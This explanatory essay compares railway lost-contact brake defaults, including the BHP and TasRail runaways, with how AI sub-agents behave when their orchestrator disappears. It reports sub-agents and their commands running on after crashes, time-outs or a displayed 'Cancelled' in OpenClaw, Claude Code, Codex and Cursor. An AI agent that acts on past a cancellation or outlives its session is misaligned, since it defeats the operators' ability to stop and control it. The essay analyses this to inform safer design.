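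The one-hour limit makes sense for parked cars. When a locomotive leaves cars in a yard, they lose power and the beacon, and someone has normally secured them by other means. If the devices stayed on, they would drain their batteries needlessly. BHP had seen this in its trials, when drivers twice turned off the cable's power but left the electronic brakes on. After about 11 hours the devices began to cut out, and when the power came back after about 23 hours every battery was depleted. BHP then required drivers to switch to air brakes unless more than 93% of a train's electronic brakes were working.

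S-4200 also allows a deliberate shutdown: if the lead unit has switched the electronic brakes to "cutout" mode, the devices can turn off once they lose power, without waiting an hour. The one-hour rule covers devices that lose contact without having been switched to cutout. Such a device receives no power and no messages whether it is on a parked car or behind a broken connector on a hill, just as a sub-agent receives no messages whether its orchestrator has crashed or is merely slow. The rule uses only power and the beacon, although the brake pipe might have helped to distinguish the two cases, because a car standing alone gets no fresh air and gradually leaks, while M02712's pipe stayed full.

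The timer released M02712's brakes long before the batteries would have. BHP couldn't say how long the batteries normally lasted, but the ATSB understood it to be much longer than an hour, which fits the 11 hours in the trials. Another hour or two might have been enough to finish applying the handbrakes. But a longer timer would only have postponed the release, and weak batteries might have run out before the new limit.

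### The step the driver left out

The driver could have prevented the runaway by moving the brake handle to the emergency position before leaving the cab. That would have emptied the pipe, and when the devices shut down an hour later, the air valves would have kept the brakes on.

BHP's instructions had required this step since April 2017, and the driver had known the rule. In a test in August 2018, the driver correctly answered that the handle should be in the emergency position during a walking inspection when the display for the last car shows "off". In a related case, the driver answered that this would prevent "a runaway".

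That night, the driver worked from memory and believed that the locked 120% order would hold the train. The belief was reasonable because it was correct for a very similar fault. If the display showed a pressure reading, even zero, BHP's rules allowed drivers to secure the train with the locked order and the locomotives' own brakes. If it showed "off", they also had to empty the pipe and apply handbrakes. BHP had not told drivers that the cars' devices shut down after an hour, so they could not work out why the two cases differed.

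The instruction did little to draw attention to the new step. It put the step in the same sentence as two old ones, printed all three in red, and gave no reason for the change. BHP had issued 13 instructions on this type of emergency between February 2014 and April 2017, and another took effect two days before the accident. The driver remembered a supervisor's briefing about when to call an emergency, but remembered nothing about the brake handle.

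Other drivers had made the same mistake. After the accident, BHP reviewed 14 cases since June 2017 in which a similar fault had lasted more than an hour. In nine of them, including M02712, the driver had not moved the handle to the emergency position. Six of those nine trains had stopped where they could have run away. BHP had investigated the earlier cases at the time, but its records contained no evidence that anyone had checked whether the drivers followed the procedure.

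The driver was also on a sixth consecutive 12-hour night shift and had been sleeping about five or six hours a day. The ATSB thought the driver was probably tired enough to affect performance, but did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway. The step was omitted in nine of 14 cases, so a well-rested driver could easily have omitted it too. In the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022), the agency's chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, criticized the reliance on memory and the lack of cross-checks.

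### Why the automatic protection could not stop the train

Before leaving the cab, the driver had set up another safeguard. BHP's locomotives had an automatic train protection system that could request braking if a train went too fast, passed a red signal, or moved more than half a meter from a standstill while the controls were in neutral. The system detected that M02712 was rolling and requested braking. It did so again when the train passed a red signal and when it exceeded the speed limit.

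Each request went to the lead unit's brake controller. With ordinary air brakes, the controller would have emptied the brake pipe, but this train was using electronic brakes, so it sent an order through the cable instead. The lead locomotives and the first few cars were already braking at 120%, so the order added no braking there. It couldn't reach the cars behind the break, and their devices had turned off anyway.

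M02712's brake pipe was unbroken and clear, and every car still had a working air valve. Emptying the pipe soon after the train began to move would very probably have stopped it, but the protection system had no way to use the pipe and nobody was in the cab. On Sherman Hill, by contrast, the driver tried to use the brake pipe but found it blocked.

Two other possible safeguards did not work because of how the equipment was set up. The remote units had the same protection system, but in remote mode it did not enforce speed limits or guard against rolling. A separate system could stop the train if the driver showed no activity, but it turned off when the driver applied the locomotives' own brakes, which was necessary for working safely beside the train.

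A train held only by its air brakes can also start to move. A US safety notice in the Federal Register describes a train that had been standing for about three hours when its brakes released unexpectedly and it rolled toward a stop signal. Both crew members were in the lead locomotive. The engineer applied the air and dynamic brakes, and the conductor then used the emergency valve to stop the train. M02712's driver, by contrast, was more than a hundred cars away from the equivalent control.

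### What BHP had learned in March 2017

BHP had found the one-hour shutdown 19 months before the accident. On March 27, 2017, another loaded train stopped in the same area with the same kind of fault, and its driver also left the pipe full while applying handbrakes. That train did not run away. The driver noticed an odd symbol on the screen for the remote units, asked the maintenance center about it, switched to ordinary air brakes and continued.

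The next day, maintenance staff disconnected a cable to recreate the fault and saw the brakes release. They thought the batteries were starting to fail. New York Air Brake, which made the equipment, explained that devices behind a break in the cable shut down after 60 minutes. It agreed with BHP's staff that drivers needed to empty the brake pipe as well as apply handbrakes. BHP added this step to its instructions on April 5.

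BHP identified the danger and a simple remedy within nine days, but treated the remedy as a minor change of wording. It could not produce a record of a risk assessment for the new instruction, and it did not add the step to the list of critical safety controls that it checked regularly. Reviews of those controls in September 2017 and February 2018 therefore did not test whether drivers were following the new instruction. A test would probably have found a problem, because many drivers left the step out.

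The ATSB traced the weakness to how BHP introduced the electronic brakes between 2011 and 2015. BHP managed the new brakes and the changes to the train protection system largely as separate projects, without a structured process for checking how they would work together. The brakes shut down as the standard specified and the protection system sent its braking request as designed, but the combination failed, and neither project had examined it closely enough.

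BHP had received other warnings. In 2013 a company modifying the protection software gave BHP a list of 13 conditions to assess, several of which could lead to a train moving unintentionally. Another company raised the list again during work in 2015 and 2016, but BHP had no record of reviewing it. When BHP assessed the new connectors in 2018, it considered that one might come apart and cut communication, but the main consequence it foresaw was the cost of a delay.

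### What BHP changed

The emergency stop had worked as intended, halting a very heavy train on a steep slope within about two minutes. Holding the train there depended on stored power, which the timer cut off after an hour, and on a person completing a second step before then. BHP's changes dealt mainly with that second step.

Five days after the accident, BHP issued a new instruction that explained why drivers had to empty the pipe. It also required them to fill in a form before leaving the cab, confirming that the handle was in the emergency position and the pipe pressure was zero. They then had to confirm this by radio with a supervisor or coordinator. Checking the pressure is an improvement because it shows whether the pipe has emptied, not just whether the driver remembers moving the handle. BHP also built software to analyze the locomotives' data logs and check whether drivers were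 following the procedure.

Because these measures still relied on people, BHP and its suppliers developed software that lets the train protection system use all the train's brakes, including the air brake. The system could then stop a rolling train even if the cable had failed and the driver had forgotten the handle. BHP had tested the software successfully on several locomotives and was still installing it across the fleet in January 2022, more than three years after the accident.

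According to ATSB's preliminary report, *Runaway loaded ore train M02712* (2019), BHP also planned to look into a longer limit on the timer, which would reduce battery performance, and into equipment that would empty the pipe automatically under certain conditions. Automatic emptying would go further than a longer limit, because once the pipe is empty the brakes no longer depend on the batteries. But it would slow recovery from a minor fault, since the driver would have to refill the pipe along almost 1.8 miles of train before moving off.

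On November 20, 2018, Australia's rail safety regulator urged other railways to check whether their electronic brakes had the 60-minute release, and whether their train protection would work if those brakes failed. It later cautioned that a product may be unsafe in a new installation even if it meets a standard or has worked safely on another railway.

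## When is stopping safer than carrying on with the last order?

Stopping is the safer default when orders go out of date quickly, a needless stop does little harm, and lost contact usually means something has broken. When contact is lost, radio-linked remote units hold their last order, while cable-linked trains stop. Freight-yard locomotives driven by radio from a portable controller must also stop, within seconds.

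### Driving a locomotive from the ground

Yard crews sort cars into trains by pulling and pushing them between tracks. Traditionally, an engineer drove the locomotive while two workers on the ground set the switches, coupled the cars and signaled when to move. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety of Remote Control Locomotive (RCL) Operations* (2006) explains how remote control removes the engineer. A worker on the ground wears a transmitter, and a computer on the locomotive operates the throttle and brakes, so the cab can be empty.

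US regulations, as published by FindLaw, allow at most five seconds without a signal. The equipment must then cut the pulling power and make a full service application of the brakes. The transmitter also has a tilt switch that triggers a harsher emergency application, because a tilted transmitter may mean that the worker has fallen and been hurt.

The equipment limits the locomotive to 15 miles an hour. At that speed, it travels 110 feet in five seconds, or about two car lengths. In the 45 seconds that LOCOTROL typically waits, the locomotive would travel almost 1,000 feet, far enough to hit other cars on the track or a worker standing between them.

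### Why the defaults differ

Radio-linked and cable-linked trains both run long distances with a driver in the lead unit, so their orders go out of date at about the same speed. The main difference is that a radio link often fails when nothing is broken, which seldom happens with a cable. A needless stop also does somewhat less harm to a cable-linked train, because its cars brake almost together.

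Yard radios also lose contact often, so rare false alarms can't explain why yard locomotives stop by default. *RCL Hazard Survey* (2005), by the locomotive engineers' union BLET, quotes an operator who had ten signal losses in some shifts, three in others and none in the rest. The union's members lose work to remote control, and it collected stories rather than a representative sample. But if the operator's account is typical of even a few yards, those yards routinely have needless stops.

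Yard locomotives stop when they lose contact because their orders change so often. A locomotive may pull forward hundreds of times during switching work, and each order applies only until the cars reach the right spot. Crews also commonly move cars without connecting the air hoses, so there is often no brake pipe to serve as a second channel. The worker with the transmitter may then be the only person able to stop the locomotive.

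| | Contact lost with nothing broken | Cost of a needless stop | How fast orders go out of date | Second channel | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-linked train | Often | High | Minutes | Brake pipe | Hold |
| Cable-linked train | Rarely | Medium | Minutes | Brake pipe | Stop |
| Yard locomotive | Often | Usually low | Seconds | Often none | Stop |

The entries are rough judgments, but they fit what happened when railroads began using portable controllers outside the yard. The Federal Railroad Administration objected, partly because losing the signal would brake the train, and the braking could cause a derailment. In some yards, locomotives had stopped so suddenly after losing the signal that cars broke away, and in one case the loose cars rolled into the side of a train and derailed it. Unexpected braking can also surprise an engineer in the cab, but the engineer has more controls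 for dealing with it.

The agency recommended limiting these trains to 1,000 feet and 15 miles an hour, and keeping them off any grade of 0.5% or more that lasts over a quarter of a mile. It didn't propose that the locomotives hold their last order instead of stopping. A short, slow train on nearly level track can usually stop without much harm, so the yard default remains reasonable there.

### The Tasmanian train that did not stop

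TasRail, a freight railway in Tasmania, used a portable controller both to position cement trains for loading and to drive them on the main line. According to the ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of TasRail freight train no. 604* (2022), the receiver on the locomotive was supposed to cut the pulling power and apply the brakes at less than full strength if it lost contact with the controller for more than four seconds.

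An earlier version of the equipment braked harder, but TasRail's new locomotives skidded and wore flat spots on their wheels. The manufacturer, Air Digital Engineering, then weakened the braking on both the locomotive and the cars. The ATSB found that the skidding probably came from too much pressure in the locomotive's own brakes. Weakening the cars' brakes did not fix that and probably lengthened the stopping distance. TasRail tested the effect only in June 2018, four months after the equipment entered service.

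TasRail's records list 214 communication failures between February and September 2018, some of them probably counted twice. The failures became much rarer after late June, when the manufacturer corrected a software setting. One manager told investigators that staff saw them as a productivity problem rather than a safety problem. Drivers would reset the equipment, which they could do while the train was moving, and carry on.

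On the morning of September 21, a driver standing outside a train at the loading site overshot the mark by about 20 centimeters and switched the controller from forward to reverse. The equipment stopped responding. The driver took this for another communication failure and tried the usual resets. Meanwhile, the emergency brakes came on and released three times, then stayed off.

At 8:46 the train began to roll downhill with nobody on board. The driver signaled for full braking, switched off the transmitter, tilted it and took out the battery. Both switching off the transmitter and the train's leaving radio range should have triggered the lost-signal response, but the brakes never came on. The train ran about 20 kilometers (12 miles), passed 13 public level crossings and reached 87.5 kilometers an hour (54 miles an hour). Staff diverted it into a dead-end siding, where it derailed, and debris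 from a fence slightly injured two pedestrians.

Investigators couldn't reproduce the failure or establish its exact cause, but they found a flaw in the start-up software that could put the receiver into an endless loop. The receiver would then stop responding to the driver, keep the previous commands in force and fail to detect the loss of signal. A separate watchdog circuit was meant to detect crashed software, but it could miss this fault because the timer that kept it from tripping would continue to run. There was too little evidence to tell whether the loop occurred that morning. If it did, equipment meant to stop when contact failed was holding its last commands with no time limit.

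The receiver's emergency valve opened if it lost electrical power, so a power failure in the receiver would have stopped the train. But the response to a lost signal depended on working software. TasRail had once fitted some locomotives with a separate stop that drivers could trigger from a handheld radio, but removed it when the second version of the controller arrived. Similarly, a rule for sub-agents can fail along with the sub-agent's own program if nothing else enforces it.

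### Following a plan made in advance

Drones often have a third option, a lost-link procedure that operators program before takeoff. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in midair, and if it held its last course it would eventually leave its permitted airspace or run out of fuel. Under the procedure, it might circle at a chosen point in case the link returns, then fly a planned route to a landing site.

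The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2008 guidance called for an automatic way to recover a drone that loses its link, to keep its flight predictable. Under the agency's instructions for air traffic controllers, a drone can broadcast the code 7400 to show that it has lost its link. Controllers then look up the lost-link procedure for that drone and make the arrangements needed for the drone to follow it.

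A drone's plan for a lost link works partly because other people know it, just as drivers know that a remote unit will hold its last order. But the plan can go out of date, for example if the landing site closes during the flight, so the operator has to keep it current while the link works.

An orchestrator could likewise include a lost-contact plan with each task. The sub-agent sending notices might have orders to finish the current notice, queue the rest and alert a named employee. This takes more preparation than a single stop command, but the orchestrator can write the plan while it can still see the whole job.

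### A simple rule for how long to hold

A machine should keep following its last order while the chance that the order has changed, multiplied by the harm from acting on a stale order, is less than the harm from stopping. This is a simple illustration, not a rule that railways use.

To turn this into a time limit, suppose orders change at random, at an average rate of m per minute. The chance that an order is still unchanged after t minutes is e^(-mt), so the chance that it has changed is 1 - e^(-mt). The machine reaches its limit when H × (1 - e^(-mt)) = S, which gives:

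t = -(1/m) ln(1 - S/H)

If orders change every ten minutes on average, m is 0.1. If stopping does a fifth as much harm as acting on a stale order, S/H is 0.2 and the limit is about 2.2 minutes, when the chance that the order has changed reaches 20%. If stopping does at least as much harm as acting on a stale order, there is no limit, because carrying on is no worse than stopping even when the order has certainly changed.

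The 2.2 minutes run from the last message that confirmed the order, not from when the machine detects that confirmations have stopped. If confirmations arrive once a minute, nearly half of that time may have passed before the machine can detect a missing one.

The biggest omission is the chance that the link will return. Suppose a stop does 20 units of harm, a stale order does 10 units a minute, and the link comes back after five minutes on average. Waiting another minute then has roughly a one-in-five chance of making the stop unnecessary, which avoids about four units of harm on average. Waiting is therefore better until the chance that the order is stale reaches 40%, which takes about five minutes if the right order changes every ten minutes on average. If the link took 100 minutes to return on average, the limit would fall to about 12 seconds. Similarly, a train that loses its link in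 a tunnel has more reason to wait than one with a broken cable, because its link is likely to return sooner.

A machine usually can't tell which of these situations it is in, but a long silence makes a lasting failure more likely. A fuller model would therefore lower the chance of recovery as the silence continued. It would also account for stopping being worse at some times than at others, since there may be good reason for a train entering a tunnel not to stop until it is out.

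The simple rule also assumes that orders are no more likely to change during a silence than at any other time, which may be badly wrong for software. If corrupted data crashes an orchestrator, the same data may have made its last orders wrong, so the sub-agents lose contact just when they most need a correction.

### Applying the rule to sub-agents

Three sub-agents are updating the company's cancellation terms when they lose contact with their orchestrator. For each one, the table gives an invented but plausible ratio of the loss from stopping to the harm from carrying on. The table also includes an agent that assigns callers on a medical advice line to nurses, using a staff roster its orchestrator supplied.

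| Sub-agent's task | Assumed S/H | Limit if orders change every 10 minutes | Limit if orders change every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Above 1 | None | None |
| Editing the customer database | 0.2 | 2.2 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Sending notices | 0.01 | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Assigning callers to nurses | 0.9 | 23 minutes | 18 hours |

The document search can carry on because following a stale order wastes only some computing time, and the results may still be useful. It should still have a spending limit in case nobody ever collects them. The sub-agent sending notices should stop almost at once, because it can't take back a notice and a short delay usually does little harm. If the company had to send the notices by midnight to meet a legal deadline, stopping would do far more harm, so the sub-agent should carry on for longer before it stops.

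The database edits are harder to judge. Wrong terms can spread to other programs that read the accounts, but stopping partway may leave some customers on the old terms and others on the new ones. The 0.2 in the table could easily be too low if half-finished edits do serious damage.

The estimated rate of change matters as much as the harm. If the estimate goes from one change every ten minutes to one every eight hours, every finite limit becomes 48 times longer. A company could estimate the rate from records of how often orchestrators revise tasks after assigning them, although a history of few revisions wouldn't rule out a sudden correction from the lawyer.

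On the advice line, stopping does harm right away because callers wait with no one assigned to them. Carrying on with an old roster may send a few calls to nurses who have gone home. That is better at first, but after 18 hours most of the roster could be wrong. A plan like a drone's would suit this agent better than either stopping or carrying on by default. For example, the agent could send every call to a staffed desk after half an hour without contact.

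### Is an emergency stop always the cautious choice?

The argument for always stopping is that a stopped machine can't make matters worse, while one that keeps going might do unlimited damage. This is a good argument for the notices, and it also has some force when the effects of stopping are known but the harm from following a stale order can't be estimated.

But stopping one machine doesn't stop everything around it. In one case reported to BLET, a worker was riding on the front of a long line of cars when the locomotive pushing them lost its signal. The locomotive braked, the slack between the cars ran out, and the jolt threw the worker off, causing broken ribs and cuts. In another, a crew was letting cars roll free when their locomotive lost its signal and stopped, and the cars hit it. Some operators told the union that in some places they want to keep moving as quickly as possible.

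These accounts show that a needless stop can injure people, so a designer has to account for that risk even when stopping is the right default. They don't show that yards would be safer if locomotives held their last order. From December 2003 to December 2004, the Federal Railroad Administration counted 6.49 employee injuries per million yard-switching miles with remote control and 8.14 without it. Smaller crews may explain part of the difference, and the figures don't separate injuries caused by sudden stops, but they give no sign that stopping on signal loss makes yard work more dangerous overall.

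Frequent needless stops can also make people respond less carefully to real faults. TasRail's drivers had learned that a reset usually cleared the problem. In May 2018, four months before the runaway, a cement train stopped on a bridge and its brake pressure rose and fell repeatedly without any command. After nearly half an hour, one of the driver's resets seemed to work and the train continued. The ATSB later concluded that the controller had probably tried to release the brakes and that the locomotive's own brake system had kept them on. If a company's sub-agents halt at every brief network fault, its staff might also learn to restart them without checking why they stopped.

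Whether stopping is safer also depends on where the machine stops. M02712's emergency stop worked, but it left the train on a steep hill with brakes that would release an hour later. Before making an emergency stop the default for a sub-agent, its operator should interrupt the sub-agent at several points in a trial run and check the state of the accounts, the unsent notices and any callers still waiting.

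## What do sub-agents do today when their orchestrator disappears?

Agent systems have no common default for what happens to sub-agents when their orchestrator disappears. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that runs on the user's own computer, lets sub-agents keep running after their orchestrator finishes or times out. Jido, a toolkit for building agents, stops sub-agents unless the developer chooses otherwise. Users of several coding tools have found commands still running after they closed the program or cancelled the agent that started the commands.

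### OpenClaw lets sub-agents carry on

OpenClaw runs its agents inside a background program called the Gateway. An agent can start sub-agents, which can start their own, up to five levels deep by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes different responses depending on how the orchestrator ends.

| What happens | What the sub-agents do |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator finishes or times out | Carry on |
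| A user stops the orchestrator's run | Stop, along with any sub-agents of their own |
| The Gateway restarts | Resume, after a check on the user's permissions |

It makes sense for sub-agents to keep working when the orchestrator finishes normally. The orchestrator doesn't wait after starting a sub-agent, so it may finish its turn while the sub-agent is still working, and stopping the sub-agent then would break normal use. A time-out is more worrying because the orchestrator may have got stuck, but OpenClaw lets the sub-agents continue in that case too. In the contract example, the third sub-agent would keep sending notices after the orchestrator timed out.

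Even a deliberate stop can leave work running. Commands that an agent started as background jobs continue after a user stops the orchestrator. One kind of cancel request ends the current conversation turn but leaves the sub-agents running. A stop request that arrives while the orchestrator is finishing sometimes fails to reach the sub-agents. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, and its chat command for stopping everything shows how many sub-agents stopped and how many didn't, so a user has a chance to notice any that are still running.

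A time limit could end an orphaned sub-agent, meaning one still running after its orchestrator has stopped or become unreachable. OpenClaw once had such a limit by accident. According to *Agents*, a set of changes to OpenClaw's code, orchestrators often started sub-agents without setting the optional time limit. The software then applied a general limit and killed the sub-agents after ten minutes, even if the user wanted no limit. The developers changed the default to no limit because sub-agents often do long jobs. This fixed the interruptions but also removed a limit that would have stopped orphans.

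OpenClaw also has a two-hour "stale-run window", which affects only its records and doesn't stop a sub-agent from running. If OpenClaw has no record that a sub-agent ended, it stops counting that sub-agent as active after two hours, or later if the sub-agent has a longer time limit. Without this window, a crashed sub-agent could occupy one of the user's limited slots forever.

In an OpenClaw document that appears to be older, the window applied to every sub-agent without a recorded end. A sub-agent on a three-hour job could drop off the active list while still working, and another could take its slot. In the newer version, a sub-agent stays on the list as long as the software can confirm that something is running it. The list is still only a record, like the lead unit's screen, which can show a remote unit pushing after it has gone to idle.

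### Resuming after a restart

If the Gateway crashes, the orchestrator and its ordinary sub-agents stop together, because they run in the same process. The older version of OpenClaw then automatically resumed only the recently interrupted sub-agents, using their saved conversations, and tried to notify whoever had requested the work. If a sub-agent had to be resumed several times in quick succession, the software stopped trying and left the problem for a person to fix.

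Automatic resumption protects long jobs from brief faults, but it could also restart work for someone who no longer has permission to order it. Before resuming a job, the newer version of OpenClaw rechecks the account, role, device and access rights of the person who authorized it. If that person's access has ended or the shared password has changed, the sub-agent stays stopped and its partial results remain available for inspection.

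A resumed sub-agent also has to check any action whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose the Gateway crashed just as the third sub-agent was sending a notice. The notice may have gone out, and sending it again could confuse the customer. OpenClaw restores the sub-agent's conversation without repeating the interrupted command, so the sub-agent can look for evidence that the notice went out before trying again.

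The permission check tests whether the person may still give the order, but not whether they still want it carried out. If the lawyer found the error in the new terms while the Gateway was down, everyone's permissions would be unchanged and the sub-agent could resume sending the old notices. Railways are stricter, because a remote unit that has idled down stays idle after radio contact returns until the driver restores it. OpenClaw requires a new order only if someone had explicitly stopped the sub-agent.

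### Jido stops them by default

In Jido, a sub-agent shuts down by default when its parent, the agent that coordinates it, dies. The documentation recommends this default for most work, particularly if the work has no purpose without the parent or can safely start again later. For each sub-agent, a developer can instead choose to have it carry on silently, or carry on and receive a message that it has lost its parent, along with the reason.

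Before sending that message, Jido deletes the parent's address from the sub-agent's current records and saves it separately as history, so the sub-agent can't keep trying to report to a dead parent. Depending on what the developer wrote, the sub-agent can raise an alert, switch to background work or wait for a new coordinator.

In Jido, a new coordinator has to adopt the sub-agent explicitly. Jido rejects the adoption if the sub-agent is dead or already has a parent, and it doesn't reconnect sub-agents automatically when their old parent restarts. This prevents two coordinators from both claiming the same sub-agent. LOCOTROL has a similar safeguard for linking locomotives, using identifying codes and a brake pipe test to keep a remote unit from responding to the wrong driver's commands.

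The three settings suit the three sub-agents in the contract example fairly well. The one sending notices should stop. The one searching documents can carry on silently because it changes nothing. The one editing the database could use the message to finish the account it is working on and then wait for adoption.

Jido detects a parent's death by monitoring its process, which is more reliable than inferring it from missing messages. But Jido's setting would presumably do nothing if the parent were stuck or waiting a long time for a language model to answer, because its process would still be running. The setting also doesn't preserve work when the whole system stops, because Jido keeps its record of which sub-agents belong to which parent in memory and loses it.

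### Claude Code ties sub-agents to a session

In Claude Code, each sub-agent belongs to one session, a single continuing conversation with the user. Claude Code saves the sub-agents' histories separately from the main conversation. After restarting the program, the user can reopen the session and have Claude resume a sub-agent with its earlier work intact. The user starts this recovery, whereas OpenClaw can start it automatically.

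In Claude Code, the orchestrator can restart a sub-agent it stopped by sending it another message. But if the user stopped the sub-agent, the software rejects the message with a notice that the agent was cancelled. For a short time after stopping it, the user can restart it by typing into its transcript. The user's order therefore takes priority over the orchestrator's, which matters if the orchestrator is working from old information.

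Claude Code has other ways to run several agents besides sub-agents. Agent view, which is still in preview, lets users start separate sessions that continue after they close the view. Agent teams, in which several sessions work together, are off by default, and Anthropic warns of known limitations in how they resume and shut down. Closing a window may therefore stop the work or leave it running, depending on which feature started it.

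Anthropic's instructions for sub-agents explain how to resume one after a restart, but not what a crash does to one that is running. A user's bug report, reposted in SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, describes sub-agent processes that stayed open after the parent session crashed, timed out, received a keyboard interrupt or ended normally. They accumulated and used a lot of memory. The repost is a weak source, and it doesn't show that the leftover processes were still doing any work, since a process can stay open while waiting for input that never comes.

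### Commands that outlive the agent

An agent often acts by starting another program, such as a script or a test. On Linux and macOS, if the agent ends and nothing shuts that program down, the operating system assigns it to a general-purpose parent process and it keeps running. Stopping an agent properly therefore also means finding and stopping everything it started.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a leak of this kind. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when a Codex sub-agent finished its task, the shutdown routine ended the sub-agent's command-line processes but left its tool servers running. These small helper programs, which connect an agent to outside tools, continued to take up memory after the sub-agent had gone. The leak happened during a normal shutdown, when the orchestrator hadn't crashed.

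Two reports from users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describe programs that were still running. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, an agent retried software tests that had hung. After the user closed Cursor, several copies of the tests were still running and using a lot of processing power. The leftover tests were easy to miss because the reopened editor might show only the user's own terminal.

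The other report, *1.7.11*, named after a version of Cursor, is more worrying. The user stopped an agent that was running a script, and the screen showed "Cancelled", but the script kept running until it finished. The user still saw the problem in a version from October 2025. If that script had been sending the company's notices, a manager could have read "Cancelled" and walked away while the remaining customers received the wrong terms.

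Contact can also fail in the other direction, so that an orchestrator treats a failed sub-agent as still running. *When Your Sub-Agent Dies and Nobody Notices*, a blog post about a bug report for OpenClaw, describes three sub-agent sessions that failed without notifying the orchestrator. One failed immediately because it lacked permission for its task, but the orchestrator told the user for 40 minutes that it was running.

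These reports show that such failures happen, and the main harms they describe are wasted computing and time. The reports come from individual users, and companies have reasons to keep more damaging cases private.

### How common are these failures?

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant count. The team collected 22,848 closed reports, called issues, from 21 popular GitHub projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to involve several agents working together, and the team kept 944 of these after checking them by hand.

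Problems with coordinating and running agents were the largest group, at 22.0% of the 944. Within that group, three types concern when work ends:

- In a termination failure, agents continue after they have met a valid condition for stopping. In one example, a receiving agent ended its part but the program kept running.
- In an infinite loop, agents have no working condition for stopping. One user's agents repeated their tasks endlessly, and the agent meant to combine the results never ran.
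- In a premature termination, work stops before all the agents have finished, as when a chain of agents stopped after the first one.

Termination failures made up at most about 4% of the 944 issues. The two most common types in the group were faulty handoffs between agents, with 62 issues, and steps running in the wrong order, with 40, so there can't have been more than 40 termination failures.

Even that figure covers more than orphaned sub-agents, because agents can miss a stopping condition while the orchestrator is working normally. The closest match to a broken link is a smaller category, connection problems between agents. It contains six issues, or about 0.6%, including one where a network fault cut off communication between two agents.

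The researchers' filtering makes all these percentages uncertain. In a trial on 500 randomly chosen issues, people identified 102 (about 20%) as involving several agents, but the final share in the full collection was only about 4%. The final selection must have been much stricter or missed many relevant issues. Judging by the trial figures, the language model missed 20 of the 102 issues that people had identified, often because the text didn't mention multiple agents explicitly. A report that only complained that a script kept running after cancellation might be easy to miss for the same reason.

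Coordination accounts for a much smaller share of problems in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which classified 5,669 bug reports from five toolkits, including LangGraph and AutoGen. It placed 92.31% in the stage where an agent reasons, uses tools and carries out its task. The other four stages, one of which covers communication and coordination between agents, made up less than 8% combined. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Rehman and colleagues deliberately selected problems involving several agents, while Zhu and colleagues included bugs that a single agent could have. Zhu and colleagues also describe their largest stage as broad, so it may contain some failures to stop.

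Of the 5,669 reports, 76% described software that did the wrong thing, and the researchers recommend testing for more than crashes. A sub-agent that keeps running after its orchestrator disappears is hard to catch with a test that only looks for crashes, because the sub-agent hasn't crashed.

### Agents that don't recognize the end of a task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is based on records of agent runs instead of bug reports. It covers 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems doing programming, math and general tasks. Human experts first read about 150 runs closely and listed 14 kinds of failure, a list known as MAST. An OpenAI model then used the list to label the full collection.

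Failing to recognize that a task was complete accounted for 12.4% of the failures, and repeating steps for 15.7%. Both can happen without a lost connection. When a sub-agent doesn't recognize that it has finished, its orchestrator can often end the job or ignore the extra work, but an orphaned sub-agent has no orchestrator to do either. Losing the orchestrator and failing to recognize completion could make each other worse, although MAST didn't test them together.

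A system can lose work when a subordinate agent stops too readily, as well as when one carries on too long. The study gives an example from ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, in which the agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the rate of successful tasks by 9.4%.

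The percentages are approximate, because the labeling model found only 77% of the failures that human experts identified, and about 83% of the labels it applied were correct. The runs also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be better at recognizing when they have finished, but they still can't receive a cancellation from an orchestrator that has crashed.

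MAST also provides little information about agents that run separately. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's runs came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures in MAST, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, depend on the agents sharing a process. When each agent keeps private records, other failures appear, including records that disagree. In the contract example, the orchestrator might have recorded a notice as cancelled while the sub-agent recorded it as sent.

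### What the counts leave out

None of these studies can show how often sub-agents in real use keep running after they lose their orchestrator. That would require a count of how many times orchestrators disappeared and a record of what each sub-agent did next, and bug reports provide neither. Ten reports of runaway sub-agents in a project could come from a thousand runs or from ten million.

Bug reports probably undercount orphans in particular, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. The Cursor user who found leftover tests had looked through the computer's list of processes, which many people never do. Such faults can also be hard to reproduce. Among 128 unsolved issues, Rehman and colleagues found 27 in which developers had trouble reproducing the problem. Users are also unlikely to report behavior that the documentation describes as normal, such as an OpenClaw sub-agent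 continuing after its orchestrator times out.

Records from companies that run agents would be more useful. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalog of 63 incidents from systems in real use, including runaway loops, endless retries and agents that exhausted their budgets. These cases confirm that agents can keep running and waste resources outside the laboratory. But the catalog doesn't count runs that ended properly, and an agent can get stuck in a loop while its orchestrator is still present.

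Railways have had better data, though Union Pacific made poor use of its records of lost signals on Sherman Hill. A company running sub-agents could similarly log each lost orchestrator, how long its sub-agents continued without it, and what they changed in that time.

### What the protocols ask for

Frameworks differ partly because developers can choose their own defaults. Protocols set common rules for how programs exchange messages, so they could make the response to a lost connection more uniform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic in 2024, connects AI programs to outside tools. Under its June 2025 specification, a tool server reached over the web should not treat a disconnection as a cancellation. To cancel a request, the AI program should send a separate message.

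This rule suits unreliable networks. If a phone or laptop briefly loses its connection, a long database search can continue and the user can collect the result later. But a crashed program can't send a cancellation message, so a server that follows the rule will normally finish the request. A remote unit that holds its last order behaves similarly, except that the brake pipe and a timer limit how long it carries on.

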